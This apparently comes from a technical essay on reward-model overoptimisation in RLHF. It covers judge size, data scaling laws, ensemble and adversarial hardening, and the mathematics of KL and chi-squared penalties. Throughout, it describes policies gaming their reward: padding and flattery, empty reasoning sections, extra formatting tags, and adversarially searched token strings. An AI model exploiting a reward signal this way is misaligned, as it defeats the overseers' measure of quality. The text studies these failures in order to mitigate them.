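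The experiment's reward models, or judges, were language models that picked the better of two stories. They had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, while the policies had up to 8 billion parameters. Each judge stayed fixed while DPO trained a policy on fresh pairs of the policy's own stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out human-written stories, yet in seven of eight matched settings the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak. In one reasoning judge's training run, an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

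The comparison between the two kinds of judge is shaky because the gold judge is also answer-only and may share the preferences of other answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different and much larger model to compare the best outputs, it preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of the settings where the answer-only judge won, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. A judge that sees each prompt separately cannot detect this repetition, though a person reading a few of the stories in a row would have noticed it.

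Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding on reward-model size. But larger policies also seemed to find a judge's weaknesses sooner, which Gao and colleagues did not see. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the two smallest at around step 460, near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues measured KL and Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but I would not rely on policy size being harmless.

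### How much a given amount of data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Four years later Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the base model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

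The smaller of K and log M limits the gain. With plenty of data, the gain grows with the square root of K, as in the early part of Gao's curves. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, more optimisation produces no further gain.

The proof treats post-training as choosing from a large pool of responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool are admissible answers. People compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The proof bounds the gain with two separate arguments.

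- The limit from K holds however much data there is. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards gets an average response. To do better it has to shift probability toward the upper tail of the normal distribution, and a standard inequality from information theory shows that K nats of shifting can raise the average by at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any of the others, so choosing one of those is worth no more than the average. The best the policy can hope for is the best of the admissible responses that someone compared. There are at most about 2pM of these, and the highest of that many normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

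A policy can come within a constant factor of this upper bound. The proof ranks √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, and the policy picks the top-ranked response from a random subset whose size is set by K. Noisy labels lower the constant but do not change the form of the law.

In practice, the optimisation budget K should be of order log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Since p is unknown for real prompts, this rule doesn't give the right budget for a particular dataset, but it does show how the budget should change as M grows. A hundredfold increase in comparisons justifies at most about 4.6 extra nats, because log 100 ≈ 4.6. For best-of-n, that means drawing up to a hundred times as many samples.

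Those extra comparisons add a modest gain. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.83 to 3.55, so under the theory's form, a hundred times more data gives about 25% more gain. Another hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add about 17%.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold labels, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. One fixed 4-billion-parameter policy wrote all the responses. They ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at each data size. They then repeated the test with an idealised version of RL that reweights the same 8,192 responses instead of training a policy.

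With noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels, the √log M curve explained around 95%. These results support diminishing returns well, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0%), and only the larger proxies with noiseless labels clearly favoured the square root.

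Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so M grew only as the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts, and collecting more labels on the same prompts might work less well. The theory assumes that a label on one response carries no information about any other response. But real reward models are useful because they generalise, and in this experiment all the gain came on prompts that the proxy had never seen. The theory accounts for generalisation only through p, so its limit describes the measurements well but is not a literal ceiling for a real reward model.

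The proof also doesn't account for the decline in gold reward. Its proxy is the best possible estimate given the labels, and it gives an average score to any response the labels carry no information about. If this proxy is optimised too hard, the gold reward levels off. With real proxies the gold reward falls, because a trained network extrapolates to such responses instead of giving them an average score.

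Finally, the theory requires people to choose the pairs without knowing the rewards. In iterated RLHF, people compare outputs from a policy that earlier labels have improved, so the limit does not apply. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection for future work.

### Hardening a fixed reward model

Several methods try, without collecting new human labels, to lower the scores that the data don't support. If one of them worked perfectly, the gold reward would level off instead of falling.

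The oldest of these methods is the ensemble, in which several reward models score each response. Suppose five models give one response the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and give another response 3.5 each. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.5, but only because one model gave it an 8. Using the lowest score instead ranks the second response higher, 3.5 to 3. So does subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores, which is 4 for the first response and 0 for the second.

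Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up close to Gao's. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, up to 12,500 samples, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Simple averaging still over-optimised on noisy labels.

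Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, and the policy ended up considerably worse. Coste and colleagues found that four or five models are probably enough. Each model does not have to be a complete network, since *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar gold rewards from one network with three output layers and from three separate networks.

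Ensembles work only where their members disagree. In the earlier example with answer length, all five models would give a 400-word answer a very high score, so the lowest score would also be very high and the variance close to zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem, and its subtitle states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Networks trained with different random seeds fit noise differently, so ensembles should do well against selection on noise. They help much less when the data lead every network to the same extrapolation.

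A second approach penalises outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train a network to predict both the reward and the next token in that data. If the policy chooses a token that the data would not have contained at that point, the method values everything that follows at the minimum possible reward. Other tokens keep their ordinary value. An ordinary KL penalty is less selective, because it also discourages changes that stay within what the training data covers.

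Their evidence for separating responses by whether they contain unfamiliar tokens is rather good. They collected responses from throughout RL training and checked how often the proxy agreed with a gold model. The proxy agreed 75.91% of the time on responses made up entirely of familiar tokens, about as often as on its test set, but only 58.10% of the time on responses with at least one unfamiliar token, where guessing would give 50%. Responses with unfamiliar tokens also became more common as training went on.

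Dai and colleagues prove that under their method the policy keeps improving until it is the best, according to the reward model, of those that use only familiar tokens. They report that the method beat the KL penalty and ensembles in experiments. But the reward model is still wrong about one familiar pair in four, and a policy can pad an answer or flatter the user without using unusual tokens. The method also rules out good responses of a kind that the data never contained, and only new labels could show that those responses are good.

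The third approach, adversarial training, aims to find the reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) generates responses that the reward model scores wrongly, adds them to its training data and retrains it. It reports that the resulting reward models are harder to exploit and give better results in RLHF. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against the responses that best-of-n selects. It notes that adversarial training is unstable, because the policy is optimised against a reward that keeps changing.

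*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides the most direct test of how adversarially training a reward model affects RL. It trained Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. With the adversarially trained ones, the policies tended to stay closer to the base model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. A policy that learns nothing also stays close to the base model, so the evidence of improvement depends on the judge's preference. Language-model judges share some of the biases that these policies might be exploiting, and I'd want to see the same comparison with human judges before treating the problem as much reduced.

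Adversarial training also needs a correct label for each response it finds. Anyone can mark down gibberish without reading it closely, but it is much harder to label a fluent answer that has a mistake in the middle or is slightly too agreeable. An automatic search can find thousands of these answers, but somebody still has to judge whether each one deserved its high score.

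## What does the KL penalty toward the base model do?

Most RLHF training does not maximise the reward model's score alone. It maximises the average score minus a charge for moving away from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient β sets how much the average score must rise to justify each additional nat of divergence from the base model. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.1 points. The penalty takes little compute. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the training code uses the policy's own sampled responses to estimate the divergence, then subtracts β times the estimate from those responses' scores.

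### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Write each reward as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and put everything inside one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a probability distribution:

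$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the base model gives two responses equally often, and they score 1 and 0. The best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and 99.995% at β = 0.1. The best policy depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

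Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. When β is small, the reward counts as strong evidence. Without any penalty, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring response every time, which they call distribution collapse. This would happen even with a flawless reward model, so the penalty would still help by preserving the variety and fluency of the base model's writing.

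Bayes' rule does not correct errors in the evidence, however, so errors in the reward model carry over into the posterior. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their reading gives little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it does not explain why average reward in RLHF runs tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

Part of that pattern follows from the formula if the base model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ then shifts the score distribution up by σ²/β, at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2KL). This compares finished policies at different values of β, whereas the observed pattern held during training. Choosing β indirectly sets how far the best policy is from the base model. With σ = 1, that distance is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 8 nats at β = 0.25.

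### How much protection it gives

Suppose the reward model overrates some responses, called exploits, and scores them r higher than all other responses, which score about the same as each other. The best policy under the KL penalty gives exploits half of its probability when $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 1/p, where p is their total probability under the base model. If p is one in a billion, r must be β × log(10⁹), or about 20.7β.

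| Base probability of the exploits | Overrating needed at β = 0.1 | Overrating needed at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1.4 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.1 | 20.7 |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 2.1-point lead for the exploit means that the reward model predicts people will prefer it 89% of the time. An error of that size is serious but not unusual, while a 20.7-point lead would be extraordinary.

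The policy changes abruptly from safe to unsafe as the reward model's error grows. Suppose the base model produces exploits with a probability of one in a billion, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. If the reward model overrates these exploits by 1.5 points, the optimal policy produces them 0.3% of the time, but at 2.5 points this rises to 98.6%.

Long stretches of gibberish are far rarer than one in a billion, so the penalty excludes them easily. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an automatic search for token sequences that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would score highly. The best one scored less than 3 points above the average for the chatbot Llama 2, but its log-probability under that chatbot was about −1,340. It would have needed to score about 134 points above the average to take half of the best policy's probability at β = 0.1.

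The KL penalty does less to prevent padding and flattery, because the base model already writes padded and flattering answers. At β = 0.1, a habit that appears in one in ten of the base model's responses needs to add only a fifth of a point of reward to outweigh the penalty. This fits Singhal and colleagues' experiments on length, in which 85% of the reward gain still came from longer answers under a stronger KL penalty.

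### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while training a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size. At any given KL distance from the base model, runs with a penalty had the same gold reward as runs without one, but they stopped moving away from the base model sooner.

At a given KL, the penalty increased the proxy reward. The formula predicts this, because π\* has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the base model. But the gold reward did not rise with it, so the gap between the two widened.

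Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. PPO also limits how far each update can go, which indirectly slows the growth of KL. They noticed that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, but they did not know why.

Distance from the base model still matters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping at a chosen KL is itself an implicit form of KL regularisation, so the experiment compared two ways of limiting that distance. In both, the right distance depends on where the gold reward peaks, which developers can't observe outside an experiment. If β is too small, the penalty lets the policy settle past the peak.

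### When errors have heavy tails

A limit on KL can also fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, with no gain in true reward. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Extreme errors are then large enough to outweigh their rarity.

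If the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than t points is 1/t³, the base model writes a response overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a billion tries. A policy that copies the base model 99% of the time and otherwise gives one of those overrated responses raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.15 nats, because the logarithm of a billion is small and counts toward the divergence on only 1% of responses.

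A higher threshold raises the proxy reward even more per nat of KL divergence. Responses overrated by more than a million points have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that gives one of them once in a thousand responses gains at least 1,000 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.03 nats. The other 999 responses come from the base model, so the true reward hardly changes unless the rare responses are extremely good or bad.

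In the general construction, the policy gives responses with reward above the threshold t with probability c/t. The average gain is at least about c, and the KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises. For a light tail such as the exponential, log(1/p) grows as fast as t, so the same gain of 10 points requires about 10 nats of KL whatever the threshold.

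The formula for the best policy also fails when the reward has a heavy tail, because the sum Z is then infinite for every β. No best policy exists, however large the penalty coefficient. Capping the reward would solve this but could distort the reward when its true values include rare, very large ones, such as a trading agent's profits.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling 7B, another 16,000 texts by a Llama chatbot. The scores of the chatbot's texts looked close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but overall the evidence pointed to light tails. Even with heavy tails, an ordinary training run might never find policies that exploit them, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. A response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸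 will almost certainly not turn up in a million episodes, unless a series of smaller exploits makes it more likely.

When the errors have light tails, the result depends mainly on whether they are independent of quality. If they are, $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. The best policy then has the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, but a larger KL divergence from the base model because it also favours responses whose reward is overestimated. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, if the true reward has no upper bound.

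But gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on response quality. In one of their examples, a slight dependence is enough. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of average quality, have any error. If those errors are large enough, the highest scores all go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and optimising harder returns the true reward to its starting level. The KL term cannot prevent this, and they conclude that it does not by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

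### A stricter penalty

Two groups propose replacing or supplementing KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it rises slowly as a policy favours rarer responses, whereas chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. A policy that gives only responses with a base probability of one in 1,000 has a KL of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999. If the base probability is one in a billion, KL triples to 20.7 nats, while chi-squared rises to about a billion.

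Limiting chi-squared also limits how far reward errors can inflate the score, because the distance factor that multiplied the reward model's error in the earlier bound is the square root of 1 + χ². Limiting KL does this much less reliably.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, which adds one term to the DPO formula. This amounts to applying the KL and χ² penalties together. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's base probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11 instead of 22,000.

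In one of their examples, the base model gives a safe response worth 0.5 half of the time. Two rare responses, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, are worth 1 and 0, and everything else is worth 0. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons may well contain neither rare response, so the reward model can swap their values. If it does, and β is 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, while the χPO policy gives it about 0.5% of the time and the safe response almost always. A KL penalty with β = 0.15 would also have done well, giving the safe response 94% of the time, but choosing that value requires some idea of how wrong the reward model is.

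χPO is guaranteed to produce a policy nearly as good as any policy that the comparisons cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. Methods without this protection need data that cover every policy the training might produce. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the base model wrote the compared responses, and that the policy class can represent the best policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give the same guarantee when preferences can be circular.

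The test of χPO used the Reddit summarisation data, a model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a common baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. The difference is large when the developer trains too long or sets β too low. Badly chosen settings do much less harm with χPO, but there is no good evidence here that it beats well-tuned DPO.

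*Correlated Proxies* reaches a similar recommendation from a different starting point. It proves a lower bound on the true reward, given the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the base model's responses:

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33. At a divergence of 4, the bound is negative, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain. A developer who has an estimate of the correlation can calculate the bound without seeing the true reward, but the bound may not be positive for any policy.

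In the RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each, the KL penalty gave a score of 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. The experiment shows that some penalty is far better than none when training runs to the end. It gives little evidence about which penalty to use, because the difference between them is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The best coefficients were also chosen using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

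The choice of what the penalty measures mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes to each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the doses did not improve on the base policy. Penalising changes in how often each combination of glucose level and dose occurred raised the true reward from about −72,600 to −47,600. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they could differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

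### What the penalty costs

The formula for π\* also applies to good responses. If the base model would write an excellent answer once in a billion tries, that answer also needs a reward lead of 20.7β to take half of the probability. Better-than-usual answers to hard questions may well be rare under the base model, and the penalty on them works against the purpose of training.

The KL penalty also preserves the base model's faults. Suppose the base model makes a certain mistake in 30% of its responses, and the reward model correctly deducts 0.1 points for it. The best policy still makes the mistake 14% of the time at β = 0.1, and 28% of the time at β = 1. A finite deduction never removes a fault completely, though Korbak and colleagues note that one can instead define the target distribution to give unacceptable text a probability of zero.

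Coste and colleagues saw this drawback in practice when a single reward model needed a strong penalty. But the penalty can also help preserve skills that the reward model doesn't measure. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the KL divergence from the initial model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier skills a model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the initial model even without a penalty. If so, the explicit penalty adds less than one might expect.

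### Which policy to stay close to

The "reference" in a KL penalty can be any of several policies. The penalty discussed so far uses the base model, which stays fixed throughout a run. This penalty limits how far the trained policy can move from the base model in total, and it preserves the base model's fluency and skills.

PPO also limits each update relative to the policy that generated the current batch of responses. Once an update has raised a token's probability by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%, the training objective no longer rewards raising it further. This clipping keeps training stable, since the batch becomes a poor guide to the policy's behaviour once the policy has changed much. But it doesn't limit the total change over many updates. KL grows with the square of the change, so a hundred steps of 0.001 nats in the same direction can take a policy about 10 nats from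 its starting point.

The reward model's accuracy depends on the data-collection policy, because people compared that policy's outputs. In the simplest form of RLHF, this policy is also the base model, as Huang and colleagues assume in their proof, so a penalty toward the base model also keeps the trained policy near the labelled data. If the labels come from somewhere else, such as a public dataset of other models' answers, the penalty doesn't necessarily do this. The trained policy can stay very close to its base model while writing text unlike anything the labellers saw.

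The policies also separate in iterated RLHF. After a few rounds, people are comparing outputs from a policy some distance from the original base model, and a penalty toward that model pulls the policy away from the newest labels. Developers can instead move the reference forward, so that each round starts from the last round's policy and penalises distance from it. If every round reaches its best policy, the result after K rounds is

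$$\pi_K(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r_1(y) + r_2(y) + \dots + r_K(y))/\beta}$$

where r₁ to r_K are the reward models of the successive rounds. If the reward model never changes, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as a single round at β = 0.1. The lead that one-in-a-billion exploits need falls from 20.7 points to 2.1. Moving the reference forward without new labels is therefore just a gradual way of weakening the penalty.

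When the reward model is retrained and the reference moves each round, the policy depends on the sum of the reward models' scores. Suppose the first reward model overrates an exploit by 5 points and β is 1. The exploit becomes about 148 times as likely relative to other responses. If the second reward model scores it 5 points below the others, the second round exactly cancels the increase. But if the second model gives it an average score, the exploit stays about 148 times as likely, because the new reference already includes the first round's mistake. With the original base model as the reference, the second round would have removed the increase, because the first model's scores would no longer affect the policy. The drawback is that every round's penalty would apply to the whole distance from the base model, including the part that came from real improvements in earlier rounds.

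### Use of the penalty in 2025 and 2026

A KL penalty toward a reference policy is still standard when training a policy against a learned reward model. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use one, usually with the instruction-tuned model as a fixed reference and sometimes with an earlier checkpoint from the same RL training.

Practice is more divided for reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with a KL penalty, but *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe, leaves it out. One reason is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *DAPO* also has no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, since it gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for any other.

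If the checker is right, moving far from the base model doesn't reduce accuracy, so the main argument for the penalty no longer applies. Korbak's argument about variety still does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the penalty as a way of specifying a target distribution. When β is small and the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, that target is close to the base model restricted to its correct answers. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same reward, including one that uses only one way of solving each problem.

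Some teams have kept the penalty for this reason or for stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty maintained variety better than the alternatives during long training. As training went on, though, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, and the policy almost stopped improving, so the team replaced the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards shorter reasoning, also refreshes its reference at fixed intervals, to stop the model from shortening its answers so fast that it forgets how to reason. Both methods use the penalty mainly to control how fast the policy changes.

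In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. At that value, an exploit with a one-in-a-billion probability under the base model would need only 0.002 points more reward to offset the penalty, so the penalty can hardly have stopped the policy from exploiting the reward. The policy exploited the reward by leaving some reasoning sections empty, which still satisfied the required format, and by adding extra pairs of formatting tags after the researchers introduced a reward for length.

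## Why might accuracy near the current policy be enough?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, argued that many plans for making AI safe are vulnerable because they use a helper model to train or check another model, and a determined search can find inputs on which the helper fails. In RLHF, the helper is the reward model, and training is itself a search for the reward model's errors.

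Their main evidence came from KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. They chose Go because they expected it to be a hard case, since a Go program is trained entirely to withstand opponents and also searches ahead before it moves. The attack still worked when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to for superhuman play.

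Later work has mostly supported this premise. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes slow progress even on toy problems and argues that large language models have made the problems harder. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) reports that making models larger barely improves robustness unless developers also train them on attacks. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a policy that reliably found errors in a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

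*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concludes that a model that supplies the training signal in real time has to be "robust zero-shot". It must withstand each new attack the first time the attack occurs, unless developers change the procedure, for instance by resetting the policy to an earlier checkpoint.

A reader replied in the comments that ordinary RLHF needs much less than this, provided that people keep labelling the policy's outputs. The reward model then has to capture people's preferences only among the responses that the current policy gives. Each batch of labels allows a little more optimisation, so no single reward model has to withstand unlimited optimisation. On this view, an easily exploited reward model makes training less efficient, because people have to supply more labels, but it doesn't make training fail.

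Gleave partly agreed. In principle, people could score every response and the policy could learn directly from those scores. A reward model reduces the number of labels needed, but it sometimes fails to predict how a person would have scored a response. The developer keeps the policy and can discard the reward model, so the reward model's remaining errors don't matter if the feedback has produced a good policy. Gleave doubted that people could supply labels fast enough, but his main concern was that rewarding bad behaviour, even for a while, might teach the policy something that later labels would fail to remove.

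The reply was informal, but its central claim can be made precise, first for a very small policy update and then for a larger one.

### Errors on responses the policy never gives

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO estimate the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that the average reward rises fastest. If $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, that direction is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

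Here $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the change in parameters that makes response y more probable. The formula averages these changes over the policy's own responses and weights each one by its reward. With the true reward r in place of the proxy, the same formula gives the direction that a perfect reward model would have produced. If $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$ is the reward model's error, the difference between the two directions is

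$$\text{gradient error} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[e(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\left(e(y),\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right)$$

The second equality holds because $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's responses, and the average product of two quantities equals their covariance when either one averages to zero. The gradient averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so raising the probability of some responses must lower the probability of others by the same total.

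A response that the policy never gives contributes nothing to this covariance, however badly the reward model overrates it. Constant errors also cancel, so if the reward model adds 3 points to every response to a prompt, the policy learns the same thing as it would without them. This helps because human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. The KL penalty adds no reward-model error, because it depends only on the probabilities of the two policies.

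Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable parameter (a logit) for each response. The gradient error for a response is then its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward error exceeds the average reward error. Suppose also that the reward model scores every response correctly except one. If the policy gives that response once in 10,000 times and the reward model overrates it by 10 points, its gradient error is about 0.001. If the policy gives it a fifth of the time and the reward model overrates it by 0.1 points, its gradient error is 0.016, about sixteen times as large. At this stage of training, a small error on a common response can therefore misdirect the policy more than a large error on a rare one.

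The formula also helps explain why training can raise the true reward despite the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which shows that even a small neighbourhood of policies contains pairs that an imperfect proxy ranks in the wrong order. Training moves in only one direction through that neighbourhood, and a small enough step in that direction raises the true reward as long as the gradient error is smaller in size than the proxy gradient. Pairs off the path can stay misranked without doing harm.

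However, this reasoning applies only to a single instant. As the policy changes, its probabilities change too, and so do the reward model errors that matter. Real networks also share parameters between responses, so reinforcing a common response can make a similar but rarer one more likely before the policy has ever produced it. For example, a policy that learns to end its summaries with a polite question may become more likely to end them with a plea.

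### Scores that hardly differ

Constant rewards cancel out of the policy gradient for the same reason that constant errors do. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the covariance between score and $\nabla \log \pi$ is close to zero and the policy barely learns, even if the small differences between scores rank the responses perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. Their lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of that variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound, other things being equal.

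To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. Another reward model served as the gold standard and labelled all the training comparisons. For some prompts, the comparisons were between two responses sampled from the initial policy. For the rest, they came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table shows three of the five mixtures of these two sources that they tried, with rewards normalised to a common scale.

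| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Variance of scores on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who tested these reward models on the public dataset would choose the one in the bottom row. But Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on that dataset and low accuracy on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation. During RLHF, as they point out, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so accuracy on other data can be misleading.

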